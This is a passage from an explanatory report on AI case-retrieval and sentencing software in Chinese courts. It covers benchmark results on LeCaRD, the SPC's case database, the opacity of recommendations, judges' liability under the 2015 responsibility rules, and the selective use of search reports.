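The charge can also push useful rulings down the list. In LeCaRDv1, 42% of the relevant rulings had a different charge from the case being searched for. Some pairs had a similar legal structure, such as a theft that turned into robbery when the thief used violence to escape. KELLER put 66% of the relevant rulings with the same charge in its first ten results, but only 26% of those with another charge. BM25, an older method that ignores charges, put about 37% of each group there. A judge unsure whether Mr Li's theft had become a robbery would want to see both theft and robbery rulings, and might do better with BM25.

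To check that these rulings were similar, Liu and colleagues had a language model rank them from the facts, with the charges and grades withheld. The model did clearly better than a comparison of word fragments. However, the check covered only 18 searches and involved no lawyers.

*GLIER* (2026) provides similar evidence. It describes a system that ranks cases by combining several signals, including the charge. Liu and colleagues report that removing the charge cut the system's average precision by more than 16 points out of 100. Precision also depends on which grades researchers count as relevant. *GLIER* counts only the top grade in the older LeCaRD collection but the top two in LeCaRDv2, so the same list of results could get a different precision under each rule.

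Court software may do worse than these figures. In the tests, a system reorders a small pool of candidates that someone has already collected, while a court's software has to find them among all the judgments it holds. In 47 of the 160 LeCaRDv2 searches, every candidate in the pool counted as relevant, so even a random order would have had full precision. At least one of the tested models was trained on LeCaRDv2, and Liu and colleagues could not rule this out for any of the main systems. They tested only research systems, so none of the scores is for a product that a Chinese court has installed.

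The tests also leave out civil disputes, because the audit sorts cases by criminal charge. The civil counterpart of a charge is the cause of action, such as "private lending dispute", which a court assigns when it accepts the case. Software that relies heavily on the cause of action would probably find Ms Zhao's judge plenty of private loan cases but miss the question about proof. This still needs a test in which people with legal training grade loan rulings by how well they match the disputed point.

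### Does the People's Court Case Database solve the problem?

The SPC opened the People's Court Case Database in February 2024. It contains edited summaries instead of full judgments. Lower courts, universities or members of the public can suggest a case. According to Finder, before a case is added, judges in the relevant SPC division discuss whether it applied the law properly, a senior SPC official approves it, and the SPC's Research Office reviews its form and content. There is also a procedure for updating or removing cases.

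This deals with several of the complaints. Judges don't have to wonder whether a ruling from Henan deserves attention, because the SPC has approved it for use nationwide. Vetting should also remove most conflicting rulings and invented authorities. The SPC can use the update procedure to withdraw cases made outdated by changes in the law, if its staff keep up with those changes.

The database's weakness is its small size. When Finder searched the full text for "sexual harassment", she got three cases. Several of the experienced judges she asked said the database had too few cases in any one area of law for them to make a proper comparison. Finder was writing about ten months after the database opened, and it has probably grown since.

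In Ms Zhao's case, suppose the database has two entries on the burden of proof for bank transfers. Precision at 10 then can't exceed 0.2, even though the judge might be happy with two vetted cases on exactly the right point. A fairer measure here is whether at least one relevant case appears in the first three results, which is one of the measures *GLIER* uses. If the database has no entry on the point, better ranking can't help, and the judge has to go back to the larger collections despite their faults.

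Editing can also make the cases less useful. One judge told Finder that the descriptions were too abstract and left out too many facts. A statement of the legal rule helps a judge see quickly what a case is about, but whether the case is comparable could depend on details such as what Mr Sun wrote in a text message about the older debt. The judge also said that the entries leave out the parties' names and case numbers, which makes it hard to find the original judgment and look up those details.

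Busy judges could have pointed this out earlier. The drafters say they asked for comments, but none of the judges in Finder's sample, who mostly worked in busier courts, had commented on the draft. The long approval process also delays cases on the newest questions, which are the ones judges are least likely to know the answer to already. Finder expects judges to find those rulings on the public judgments website instead.

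## Does it matter to judges that they cannot see how a result was reached?

A judge can see that a recommended case is irrelevant without knowing how the software chose it. It is less clear whether not knowing how the software works also discourages judges from using its recommendations. It probably matters little for a list of past rulings, which the judge can read, and more for a suggested sentence or a deviation warning, which may come with no supporting text. Working judges have said very little on record about this, and most of the concern comes from scholars.

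### Three kinds of opacity

Some software uses a model that nobody can interpret. A neural network may turn a loan dispute into several hundred numbers and rank one ruling above another. Even its developers can't say which facts determined the ranking, so giving the judge the program's code would not help.

Other software uses a method that people could follow if its owner disclosed it. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026), which compares judicial AI in China and in common law countries, discusses COMPAS, an American tool that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its developer treated the formula as a trade secret. When a defendant named Loomis objected in 2016, Wisconsin's highest court accepted statistics on the tool's overall accuracy in place of the formula. In China, the courts may not know much more about how the software works than their judges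 do. Zhuhao Wang, the Beijing law professor, said that the SPC had no core technologies of its own and relied heavily on companies. It had begun hiring engineers, partly to get better at auditing AI products.

Software can also show a result without reasons, even if its method is simple and public. Suppose sentencing software starts from ten months for Mr Li's thefts, adds 30% for the earlier conviction, and takes off 20% for the confession and 10% for the recovered scooter, which brings the total back to ten months. If the screen shows only the total, a judge who had eighteen months in mind learns only that the software's figure is lower. If it shows the steps, the judge can work out that the earlier conviction would have to add 110% instead of 30% to produce eighteen months, so the disagreement is probably about the starting point.

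A list of similar cases can have all of these problems. A comparison of vectors is hard for anyone to interpret, though software that uses a word-matching formula such as BM25 could at least highlight the matching words. The judge may not know how much weight the software gives to the charge, and a similarity score is not a reason. But the list comes with the rulings, which the judge can read.

How well a judge can trace the reasoning behind a suggested sentence depends on how developers built the software. Weidong Ji's *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (2021) describes the Zichuan District Court in Shandong province, which began using sentencing software in 2006 and had its own written rules for sentencing common crimes. A judge could in principle follow a calculation from such rules by hand. A model trained on thousands of past sentences gives a judge no steps to follow unless its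 developers add them. The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) describes a prosecutor who gets similar cases and a likely sentence from Shanghai's 206 system in the same few minutes, but those cases explain the likely sentence only if the software used them to calculate it.

The arithmetic behind a deviation warning is simple, but the judge needs to know what the software is comparing. Suppose it raises an alert when a draft sentence is more than 30% above the usual one. If the comparison group includes first offenders and the usual sentence is ten months, Mr Li's eighteen months is 80% above it and triggers an alert. Among repeat offenders, the usual sentence might be fifteen months, so eighteen is only 20% above it and no alert appears. A judge who can't see the group or the threshold can't tell whether to reconsider the sentence or report a fault.

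### The duty to give reasons

There is a good argument that opacity leads judges to ignore recommendations. A ruling must set out the facts, the law and the reasons for the result. Since AI output can serve only as a reference, Mr Li's judge can't justify ten months by writing that the software proposed it. If the software gives only a number, the judge still has to weigh the theft, the confession and the earlier conviction, and will have reached a sentence by the end. The software has then saved no time, and the judge remains answerable for the sentence.

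Zhuhao Wang compared AI to an entry-level law clerk who can offer some suggestions. A judge can ask a clerk why ten months seems right and put a good answer into the ruling, but can't do that with software that shows only the number.

The argument is weaker for routine cases. The reasons in an ordinary theft ruling may be a few standard lines about the confession and the recovered goods, which would fit a prison term of nine months as well as one of eleven. A judge could accept the software's number first and write those lines afterwards. The number can also be a useful check. If the judge drafts eighteen months and the software calculates ten, the judge may reread the file and notice that the stolen scooter was recovered.

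The argument also does not count against every model that nobody can interpret. If such a model finds a well-reasoned ruling on Ms Zhao's point, the judge can borrow the reasoning in that ruling.

### Can the judge simply read the recommended case?

When software recommends similar cases, judges can read them, which mostly resolves the worry about how the software found them. They can see whether the facts and reasoning fit, and use or ignore each ruling on that basis.

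Zuo's report that some judges turned to companies' search sites gives this view some support. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their ranking methods private, so judges who objected mainly to secrecy would have gained little by switching. However, a judge who types a query knows roughly why a ruling appeared, because it contains the words they searched for. Judges don't get even this rough explanation from software that recommends cases unprompted.

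Judges can't tell what the software left out by reading the rulings it shows them. Suppose forty past rulings deal with the burden of proof in loans like Ms Zhao's. Thirty favour the lender and ten the borrower, but the software shows five that all favour the lender. A judge could read all five in full and not learn that a quarter of the rulings went the other way, which is a serious gap if the judge wants to know how courts usually decide. Lim and Akdemir add that officials screen the collections of rulings the software uses and may omit controversial ones, so some of the selection happens before any algorithm runs.

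The check is also much less useful when the software recommends a sentence or issues a warning, because the judge cannot read the rulings behind the number unless the software identifies them.

### What judges have said, and what scholars say for them

Liu Guixiang, a judge on China's highest court, the SPC, has publicly listed lack of transparency among the risks of AI, along with bias and privacy leaks (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). His warning was general, so it is not evidence of why a judge in a basic court leaves a recommendation unopened.

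Finder heard an ordinary user complain that case numbers were missing from the Supreme People's Court's database. This is the closest complaint from an ordinary user about not being able to see how a result was reached, but it concerns the database's editing, not an algorithm.

Some court leaders have worried more about the opacity of judges than about the opacity of software. Ji writes that people hoped computer sentencing would expose the "black box" of judicial discretion and informal dealings. The president of the Zichuan court said that judges in his rural, mountainous area often abused their discretion, and that the software would hold them to common standards. A court leader with that view has little reason to ask first whether judges can follow the calculation.

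Inquirer Technology's *Chinese AI Helps Make Legal Decisions* quotes a Professor Qiao as saying that judges do not understand how AI reaches its decisions. That may well be true, but it might not stop judges from using AI, since people use search engines every day without understanding them.

Nyu Wang, a Virginia Tech researcher who has written about black-box problems at each stage of the Chinese court process, describes growing scepticism among the public, not among judges. In the interview with Zhuhao Wang, Nyu Wang asked whether judges would rely on sentencing recommendations so much that they gradually lost the habit of deciding for themselves. Zhuhao Wang shared this worry and warned against the "blind worship of algorithms", but gave errors, not opacity, as the reason judges might avoid the software.

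Ji's objections to sentencing software would remain even if judges could see every step. He supports software that makes searching easier, but thinks sentencing software can't properly account for local circumstances or decide which rule should prevail when rules conflict. In his view, serious trouble would begin if courts required judges to base their decisions on it.

### Opacity or inaccuracy?

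Neither Zuo's interviews nor Benjamin Chen's account separates the effect of opacity from that of inaccuracy, and judges might find it hard to tell the two apart. Suppose the software shows Ms Zhao's judge a ruling that seems to be about interest. It may be a bad match, or it may contain a paragraph on the burden of proof that the judge hasn't reached. If the software highlighted that paragraph, the judge would see why the ruling was relevant. Without the highlighting, the judge may mistake a good recommendation for a bad one and tell an interviewer that the matches are poor. Some complaints about relevance could therefore be partly about missing explanations.

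Judges who cannot see how a result was reached may distrust it or assume that the computer has considered everything. Lim and Akdemir suggest that judges who understand too little about AI may reject it wholesale. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions*, which uses Italian data, raises the opposite concern, that suggestions without explanations can unduly influence judges. Neither work measures the effect on Chinese judges. A researcher could do so by giving them equally accurate recommendations with and without reasons, then repeating the test with less accurate ones.

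If explanations led judges to use algorithmic recommendations more often, that alone would not show that the explanations had improved decisions, because a convincing explanation could also persuade a judge to accept a bad recommendation.

### Transparency to supervisors

The SPC's 2022 opinions on AI call for transparency in developing technology, applying products and operating services. Lim and Akdemir argue that transparency in Chinese courts mainly makes judges' work visible to their superiors, whereas in the common law courts of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia it mainly concerns whether the parties and the public can learn how a court reached its decision and challenge it.

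Their chief example is Faxin 2.0, a national platform inside the courts' case-handling systems. They say it recommends similar cases, shows the usual range of results and warns of deviations. It also records each search, acceptance and override under the judge's account, with the time, and supplies the records to performance dashboards. A judge who drafts a damages award outside the suggested range may therefore have to explain it to a superior. The parties see the judgment and its ordinary reasons, but not the range, the warning or any explanation of why the software treated the cases as similar.

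Papagianneas gives a similar account of the SPC's 2017 opinion on smart courts. The SPC wanted software that would allow the step-by-step supervision Fan describes, but it also wanted to give litigants easier access to information about their own cases.

Lim and Akdemir find that litigants aren't given explanations, but they don't say how much the judge can see. Their account suggests one reason courts might not press developers to explain results to judges. A supervisor doesn't need to know how the software ranked anything to check in the log that a judge ran a search or overrode a suggestion.

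The description of Faxin warrants some caution. Lim and Akdemir cite a 2019 SPC white paper for the warnings and the logs, but they date Faxin 2.0 to 2020. They also say that they describe the systems' design and official aims, and that in practice judges may comply only formally.

### Do Chinese judges see AI as a threat?

Lim and Akdemir think that common law judges see AI as a threat to their authority and that Chinese judges do not. Common law judges draw much of their power from deciding which precedents matter and how broadly each applies, so a citation invented by AI interferes with a power they regard as theirs. Chinese judges get their authority from the state and have less discretion to lose. Lim and Akdemir compare common law judges to architects and Chinese judges to civil engineers working within a central plan. They add that well-trained judges are scarce in China, especially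 in poorer regions, so standard answers from software are more welcome there.

This is plausible, but the evidence about Chinese judges is indirect. Lim and Akdemir worked from court guidelines, cases, policy documents and academic articles, and did not interview judges. For common law judges, they quote rulings against lawyers who cited invented cases. For Chinese judges, they point to the calmer, more technical tone of Chinese writing about AI errors, and one of their main examples is an article by legal scholars in a newspaper for prosecutors. They also cite Liu and Li's account of Shenzhen, where full-time judges helped develop the court's language model. Those judges may well be comfortable with AI, but they are not typical of Chinese judges.

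The comparison also mixes different uses of AI. The common law judges were angry about false citations from lawyers and litigants, while the Shenzhen court was using a tool that it had helped to design. Lim and Akdemir note that American courts have tolerated the use of COMPAS in sentencing, although its formula is secret. They also mention a Beijing court that in 2025 criticised litigants for citing fake cases, so Chinese judges are concerned about false citations too.

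Lim and Akdemir go further and say that Chinese courts would not accept letting judges depart from recommendations based on approved databases. This seems to conflict with article 5 of the SPC's 2022 opinions, which lets every user decline the software's help. If Chinese judges do feel little threat, one reason may be that they have often been able to ignore the software, as some in Jiangsu did. They would have more reason to object in a court where supervisors regularly act on the warnings.

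## Who is blamed when a recommendation is wrong?

The judge who signs the ruling takes the blame, at least under the rules of the Supreme People's Court (SPC). On 9 March 2026 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. In the draft text of his work report, this statement is part of a single sentence on AI in trials, which also calls for developing the systems cautiously. The draft does not specify any penalties. It also doesn't contain the warning about algorithms and fairness that Caixin reported, and that warning may have been Caixin's own summary.

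The same work report mentions two other cases. In one, the courts made clear that a drunk driver who switches on a driver-assistance system is still criminally liable. In the other, the court did not hold the developer of a generative AI service liable for the service's error, because the developer had taken proper care and the error had not actually harmed the claimant. Neither case involved court software, but the first follows the same principle as Zhang's statement, that a person who leaves a task to a machine is still responsible for the result.

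What happens to a judge after a mistake depends mostly on rules from 2015, and on how each court treats reversals and complaints.

### When a mistake can lead to punishment

The main text of the judicial responsibility system is *关于完善人民法院司法责任制的若干意见*, a set of opinions the SPC issued in September 2015. According to China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on improving judicial responsibility system* (2015), the SPC was responding partly to misjudged cases. The opinions ended most approval of rulings by court leaders and gave judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their cases. Ding (2024), in *法官责任的层次及展开* ("The layers of judges' responsibility"), explains that this responsibility continues after a judge transfers, resigns or retires, although the usual time limits on criminal prosecution still apply.

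Lifelong responsibility sounds stricter than it is. Leaving aside bribery and other misconduct, article 25 allows punishment in two situations:

- the judge deliberately broke the law in handling the case;
- the judge was grossly negligent, and this led to a wrong ruling with serious consequences.

Ding describes gross negligence as a failure that ordinary care, or even less, would have prevented. Suppose the software in Mr Li's theft case misreads 8,000 yuan as 80,000 and recommends four years in prison, a year more than the law allows for what he stole. A judge who signs that sentence without checking the file is probably grossly negligent, because anyone who read the file would notice the error. An extra year in prison would presumably count as a serious consequence, though the opinions don't define the term.

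Suppose instead that the software recommends twelve months, the judge agrees, and the appeal court reduces the sentence to nine. The judge chose a defensible sentence within the legal range, and the 2015 opinions give no ground for punishment.

Article 28 also protects judges by listing circumstances in which a court may not treat a ruling as a punishable "wrong case", even if a retrial has changed it. These include new evidence, a change in the law, and a reading of the law that the judge can reasonably explain. Ding adds that a ruling reversed on ordinary appeal can't be a wrong case, because it had not yet taken effect. However, he cites critics who found that some courts had counted every reversal and every case sent back for a new hearing as a wrong case.

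Ding reads the rules more strictly for other kinds of carelessness. He thinks the SPC's 1998 rules on unlawful judging, which covered ordinary negligence with serious consequences, still apply. On his reading, a judge who carelessly loses evidence can be punished even if the ruling is correct.

The procedure also now gives an accused judge some protection. The court investigates, but a provincial disciplinary committee assesses whether the judge was at fault, and the judge can present evidence and argue before it. *The long march to professionalizing judicial discipline in China* (Finder, 2021) describes rules that gave an accused judge no right to a representative or to call witnesses. Penalties under the 2015 opinions range from delayed promotion to dismissal, and the court refers suspected crimes to the responsible authorities.

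### Reversals, appraisals and complaints

A judge is much more likely to face an appeal than a disciplinary committee. Zhang's work report lists about 1.84 million appeals in 2025. Retrials cleared only 39 people of wrongful convictions that year.

A reversal can still hurt a judge's career. Under article 13, each court keeps a performance file on its judges, which affects promotion and covers the number and quality of their cases, their integrity and outsiders' opinions of them. Courts also have their own reasons to dislike appeals, because the work report presents a 2.4-percentage-point fall in the appeal rate as a sign of better judging.

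The best interview evidence on this pressure comes from *Pressures on Chinese Judges under Xi*. Xin He, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, interviewed 17 judges and three former judges from different regions and levels of court. The group leaned towards supervisors, with five vice-presidents of intermediate courts and two former presidents of basic courts.

Reversals, internal checks and public complaints reveal mistakes, and every complaint must receive an official reply. People have complained about typing errors, rudeness and judges who interrupted them. One interviewee said the court's political department, which used to support the judges' work, had become the front line.

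Some older court staff chose not to become judges under the new system because they didn't want the pressure of handling cases. They gave up status and some pay for less demanding work as assistants or in the logistics or political departments, which is stronger evidence of the pressure than a complaint would be.

A judge who does the right thing can still get into trouble over what is on record. In a basic court on the coast, a senior official privately approached a judge about a case involving his son's law firm. She refused to help, and he arranged a complaint against her. When the story came out, he lost his post, but she was also publicly criticized for not recording his approach. A judge who has seen this may worry about what the software's log shows as well as whether the ruling is right.

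We can't tell how common this fear is. Finder wrote that political sensitivities in 2020 ruled out surveys of judges' attitudes to discipline. On her blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor, she has said that the 2015 system causes judges a great deal of stress, but that is an informed observer's impression.

### Who shares the blame?

The 2015 opinions divide responsibility according to who contributed to the mistake:

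| Where the mistake came from | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| A judge sitting alone | The judge, for both facts and law |
| A panel | Its members, according to their opinions and degree of fault |
| A judge's assistant or clerk | That person, and the judge too if the judge had a duty to check the work |
| The adjudication committee, when it overrules the panel | The committee members who voted for the decision; the panel still answers for the facts it reported |
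| The adjudication committee, when it upholds the panel's mistake | The panel and the committee members who voted for the decision |
| Software | No provision |

Advice from the judges' meeting is the closest thing in these rules to a software recommendation. The advice is for reference, and the panel decides whether to adopt it. If the panel follows bad advice, its members are responsible for the ruling. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on AI give software results the same status, so following a software recommendation should protect a judge no better than following colleagues' advice.

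Software that drafts text is more like an assistant. A judge who fails to check a draft may share the blame with the assistant who wrote it, but not with software. According to Xin He, the reforms were meant to give each judge an assistant and a clerk, but most of the judges he interviewed said this had not happened. Sometimes two judges shared one assistant, or the assistants were too weak to rely on. If a weak assistant copies a bad recommendation into a draft, the judge has two sources of error to check.

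Under article 27, a supervisor is also held responsible for a wrong ruling with serious consequences if he or she neglected supervision deliberately or through gross negligence. Article 24 lets leaders demand a report when a ruling may conflict with similar rulings from their own court or a higher one. Such cases are one of the "four types of cases" that need special supervision. The SPC issued further guidance on these four types in 2021, which Finder and Papagianneas describe in *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases*.

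A deviation warning gives a division head an obvious reason to use this power. If the head sees a warning about Mr Li's sentence and does nothing, and the sentence later proves badly wrong, the log could support a charge of neglect. The head may therefore ask questions even when agreeing with the judge, though article 24 doesn't let the head change the sentence directly.

Court presidents and division heads have also returned to reviewing judges' cases on a large scale. According to the 2026 work report, they reviewed 14.16 million cases, while the courts concluded 36.2 million. If the reviewed cases were all among those concluded, these leaders reviewed nearly two-fifths of them. The report doesn't explain how blame is divided when a ruling turns out to be wrong after a leader has reviewed the draft.

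### Disciplinary cases

The work report says that 9 staff of the SPC and 995 staff of local courts were found to have broken discipline or the law by using their power over trials or enforcement. These figures include staff who aren't judges, and the report doesn't mention software in any of these cases. Ding writes that breaches of professional ethics, especially outside the courtroom, have made up a large share of judges' violations since 2013.

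Neither Ding's article nor Xin He's account of judges' responsibilities describes a judge who was disciplined after relying on a recommendation. Such cases may still have occurred, because neither scholar was looking for them and a court could discipline a judge for failing to check a file without recording that software had produced the wrong figure.

According to one of Xin He's sources, a court in Dong'an county, Hunan, held a judge to account in 2017 for seven mistakes in written judgments, including wrong places, names and sexes. Nothing suggests that software caused them, but drafting software can make similar mistakes, for example by carrying over details from another case. The judge who signs the judgment would have to answer for them even if the outcome was correct.

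### How fear of blame can push a judge either way

Suppose the software recommends ten months for Mr Li, but the judge thinks eighteen is right. The judge estimates a 10% chance of reversal after following the software and 6% after departing from it. Suppose also that a reversal brings the judge 100 units of blame, which represent consequences such as a worse appraisal and awkward questions. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the judge's choice depends on what else brings blame.

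The expected cost of each choice is the chance of reversal multiplied by the blame, plus any cost of explaining the choice.

| What the judge faces | Cost of following | Cost of departing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for reversal only | 10% × 100 = 10 | 6% × 100 = 6 | Depart |
| Explaining a departure costs 5 | 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Follow |
| Following the software halves the blame | 10% × 50 = 5 | 6 | Follow |
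| Explaining costs 5, but a reversal costs 200 | 10% × 200 = 20 | 12 + 5 = 17 | Depart |

Fear of blame leads the judge to reject the recommendation in the first row and to accept it in the second and third. In every row, the judge thinks the software's sentence is more likely to be overturned, so a judge who accepts it is relying on the software without trusting it.

If a reversal brings 100 units of blame, the judge follows the software when the burden of explaining a departure is more than 4 units. If departures need no explanation, the judge follows the software only if doing so removes more than 40% of the blame.

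The last row shows that harsher blame for reversals can make judges more independent of the software. The burden of explaining a departure is still 5, but the greater risk of reversal from following the software now outweighs it. This happens whenever the blame for a reversal exceeds 125. But if following the software halves the blame, the judge follows it however large the blame is, because the expected blame is 5% of the full amount for following and 6% for departing.

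Judges would have more reason to ignore recommendations they think are wrong if their court punishes reversals heavily and rarely questions departures from recommendations. If supervisors ask about every warning but care little about reversals, judges would have more reason to accept them.

The type of output also affects whether a judge has to explain ignoring it. A judge may not have to explain leaving a list of similar cases unopened, unless the system records that too, but a supervisor may see a deviation warning. The same judge could therefore sensibly ignore the list and give in to the warning.

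Real judges care about more than blame. A judge who believes Mr Li deserves eighteen months may impose that sentence and accept the extra questions.

### Do the interviews show avoidance or reliance?

The interviews support the example's assumption that judges worry about blame, but they don't show whether this worry makes judges more or less likely to follow software recommendations. Xin He's account of how judges are held accountable for mistakes doesn't mention recommendation tools. In a shorter essay, *Fewer illegitimate influences, more Communist Party control*, he expects control over judges to become more intense or individualised as technology advances, but he is making a prediction, not reporting what interviewees said about recommendations.

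Zuo's interviewees in Jiangsu and elsewhere often didn't use their courts' software, which is direct evidence of avoidance. But the judges who gave him a reason complained about poor matches. Fear of blame might have made them less willing to accept such matches, though Zuo doesn't report that any of them said so.

The evidence that judges rely on algorithmic recommendations to protect themselves from blame is indirect. Critics cited by Ding say that judges respond to the threat of blame by mediating instead of ruling, taking cases to their leaders or the adjudication committee, or asking a higher court what to do before they decide. In a similar case described by Xin He, a judge was going to rule for a supplier claiming 700,000 yuan for cement. After a local Party official summoned the judge and the court president and hinted that he favoured the other side, the judge tried to settle the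 case.

Judges who want protection from blame can turn to superiors who have power over them or the case. An adjudication committee can take over a decision, and a higher court can signal how it would rule on appeal. Software can do neither, so these judges won't necessarily look to a recommendation for the same protection.

Ding also cites a field study of wrong-case discipline that Wang Lungang and Liu Sida published in 2016. They found that courts had moved from punishing wrong outcomes towards checking whether judges had followed the correct procedure. If that is still true, running a required search may protect a judge better than adopting its results.

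On this evidence, fear of blame probably explains little of the non-use that Zuo found. It more plausibly explains why judges change a draft after a warning, at least in courts where supervisors see the warnings and act on them. Testing this would require comparing courts where supervisors see the warnings with similar courts where they don't.

### Can the judge shift the blame to the software?

The national rules don't let a judge shift blame to software. The 2015 opinions make no exception for a judge who followed software, and article 5 of the SPC's 2022 opinions leaves responsibility with the judge. The third row of the example, where following the software halves the blame, therefore has no basis in the formal rules.

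Following the software could even make the judge's position worse. Its results are only for reference, so a judge who accepts a recommended sentence without checking it can hardly claim to have been misled about the software's purpose. In the case where the software misread 8,000 yuan as 80,000, the recommendation explains how the mistake arose but doesn't excuse the judge for missing it.

The past rulings that software finds may protect a judge more than the sentence it calculates. Article 28 protects a reading of the law that the judge can reasonably explain. In Ms Zhao's loan case, a judge who read five rulings on the burden of proof and followed their reasoning would have a good explanation if a retrial later changed the result. Rulings found in a book would give the same protection, because the protection comes from their reasoning.

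A warning might also help a judge shift blame to the adjudication committee. Suppose Mr Li's judge keeps the eighteen months, and the division head refers the case to the committee, which orders ten. If that proves wrong, the committee members who voted for it answer for the mistake, provided the panel reported the facts properly. The judge escapes blame for the reversal, so departing from the recommendation carries only the 5-unit burden of explaining why, compared with 10 units for following it. Such a referral would be unusual in a case as simple as Mr Li's.

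Judges may get more protection from how their own court treats mistakes. A division head preparing an appraisal may judge a reversed sentence less harshly if it matched the usual range than if it triggered a warning. The 2015 opinions allow this because they require courts to assess the quality of judges' work but don't fix how much a reversal should count. A judge in such a court could reasonably expect less blame for following the software, even though Zhang told the legislature that only judges are responsible.

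## When do judges use the software to justify a ruling they have already decided on?

Judges have most reason to use the software to justify a decision they have already made when someone else will read the results, such as a division head, the adjudication committee, an appeal court or a party who needs persuading. The rules on search reports do little to prevent this, and one court intern's description of thin, unexplained reports is consistent with it. But no one seems to have interviewed Chinese judges about searches they ran after making up their minds, so we can't tell how often it happens.

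### From a settled view to a search report

Suppose the judge in Ms Zhao's loan case has heard both sides, believes that the 200,000 yuan Mr Sun received repaid an older debt, and drafts a ruling against her. The division head then asks for a search of past rulings, and the judge asks an assistant to find ones in which the lender failed to prove the loan.

According to Yuan, the searcher usually filters by cause of action, here private lending, and adds keywords for the legal issue. The reasoning in a Chinese judgment always starts with "this court holds that" (本院认为), so the searcher can jump to that phrase and quickly see how the court ruled. Suppose the first four rulings favour the lender. The assistant adds "insufficient evidence" to the query, finds two that favour the borrower, copies them into the report and stops.

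Both rulings in the report are real and address the right issue, but the division head doesn't learn about the other four. This is selective citation, which means leaving out relevant rulings because they support the opposite outcome. The SPC's 2020 guidance doesn't clearly prevent it, because a judge who finds a similar case at one level of the court hierarchy can stop searching.

The judge can also decide that the four rulings aren't similar. Sixth Tone reports that SPC documents from 2017 and 2018 didn't clearly define similarity. The 2020 guidance defines it by the basic facts, the points in dispute and the questions of law, but applying that definition still takes judgment. If the lenders in those four cases had text messages mentioning a loan and Ms Zhao has none, the assistant may be right to leave those rulings out.

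In 2021, the SPC set a stricter standard in its implementing measures on the uniform application of law, which Yuan quotes. They require search reports to reflect the results "objectively, comprehensively, and accurately". Some of the wording, such as a reference to protests by China's highest prosecutors, suggests that the measures apply mainly to the SPC's own judges. Even where they apply, a reader would have to repeat the search to discover that a report omitted something.

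The rules on timing don't help much either. China Justice Observer describes a Supreme People's Court requirement to search before making a judgment. Ms Zhao's judge has already decided the outcome when the assistant searches, but still complies because the ruling is a draft at that point.

Judges could use other tools in the same way, by opening only the recommended cases that have the result they want, or by changing a feature in the sentencing software until its figure matches their draft. No study here reports a judge doing either. Yuan tried the recommendation system in Shanghai only a few times, found its results insufficient or inaccurate, and came to rely on commercial databases. The cases that judges show their superiors may therefore seldom come from the court's own software.

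### Who the supporting cases are meant to persuade

Judges often have to justify a ruling to their superiors first. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* ("How trial management operates, and its institutional logic"), Fan (2025) describes how courts have promoted internal review (阅核制) to constrain judges after the responsibility reforms gave them more power. A division head who wasn't at the hearing can't easily weigh Mr Sun's evidence, but can quickly see that two other courts ruled the same way.

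The same report goes to the judges' meeting and the adjudication committee if they discuss the case. Yuan writes that the judge handling the case presents the similar cases there, partly to show colleagues the possible political or social effects of the proposed ruling. Under the 2021 measures, a panel that wants to depart from a guiding case or from the SPC's judgments in similar cases must suggest sending the case to the judges' meeting. According to Yuan, these bodies are generally very cautious about supporting this.

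This gives judges a strong reason to cite selectively. Reporting a contrary SPC judgment can lead to an extra meeting and probably some resistance, while omitting it has no consequences unless someone notices. Outsiders can hardly check how often this happens because, as *Black Hole of Responsibility* explains, the adjudication committee meets in private and even the parties can't see its minutes.

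Court staff put the report in an internal part of the case file, which goes with the case on appeal or retrial, so the appeal court sees it too. A judge who expects an appeal can use the report to show the higher court that the ruling had support, without the parties being able to answer it.

Judges mostly have to persuade litigants and their lawyers in person or through the judgment. Gu writes that judges can use past rulings to urge a party to settle or withdraw. Ms Zhao's judge might show her lawyer two cases in which lenders lost and suggest that she accept half the money. In a judgment, Gu says, judges tend to include the reasoning of past rulings without naming the cases. People who argue from past rulings often use a phrase such as "judicial practice generally holds", which can make one or two decisions sound like a settled position.

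A one-sided selection of cases is riskier with lawyers than with a busy superior, because lawyers can run their own searches. But Yuan rarely saw parties cite useful cases.

### What judges have told researchers

The closest survey evidence is from 2004, long before smart courts. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) summarises a survey of 130 judges from various levels of court in Guangdong province. A quarter said earlier judgments had a fairly large influence on them, but only in that they checked their decisions for consistency before finalising them. 52.3% said past cases barely influenced them, and 9.8% reported no influence.

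About 32 judges said they formed a view before looking at past rulings. The survey doesn't show what they did when those rulings conflicted with their view. Some may have changed their decisions, while others may have kept looking until they found support.

For each of the audiences above, the evidence is even thinner:

- On superiors, there is only the SPC judge's remark to Yuan about attaching lists of similar cases.
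- On the committee and the appeal court, there is Yuan's account of where the reports go, based on internships at an SPC circuit court, a Shenzhen district court and the Shanghai Financial Court, and on what some classmates saw. It gives no number of judges.
- On litigants, there is Gu's argument, which doesn't rest on interviews.

According to Yuan, the reports usually contain reasoning copied from similar cases, with no analysis of whether it applies, and readers find it hard to see the connection with the case in hand. Reports written only to meet a requirement would probably look like this, but so would reports by assistants who are short of time or don't know what a good report looks like. Xu (2025), in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, notes that judges get little guidance on how to use the similar cases they find.

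Papagianneas cites three Chinese scholars who argue that judges can shift responsibility away from themselves by deferring to an algorithm, or that relying on AI weakens supervision. Another scholar expects the opposite, because the systems record who made each decision. These are predictions about how judges will behave.

### Three acts that look alike

Li An, a law professor at Hangzhou Normal University, argues in *司法过程的直觉及其偏差控制* ("Intuition in judging, and the control of its biases") that judges often reach a first conclusion by intuition, and should then check it for bias and work out whether they can justify it. On this account, a judge who searches after forming a view may be judging carefully. The Shenzhen court's language model also writes its reasons after the judge has decided, so the order of events alone is weak evidence that a judge did anything wrong.

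In Ms Zhao's case, the judge could run the same search for any of three reasons. The first is to **check a provisional view**. The judge may think that Mr Sun should win, but want to know whether other courts would agree and be ready to change the draft if they wouldn't.

The judge may instead be convinced that the law favours Mr Sun and want a ruling that explains why. This is **finding reasons for a sincerely held view**. The judge may miss good arguments for Ms Zhao, but believes the reasons given in the judgment.

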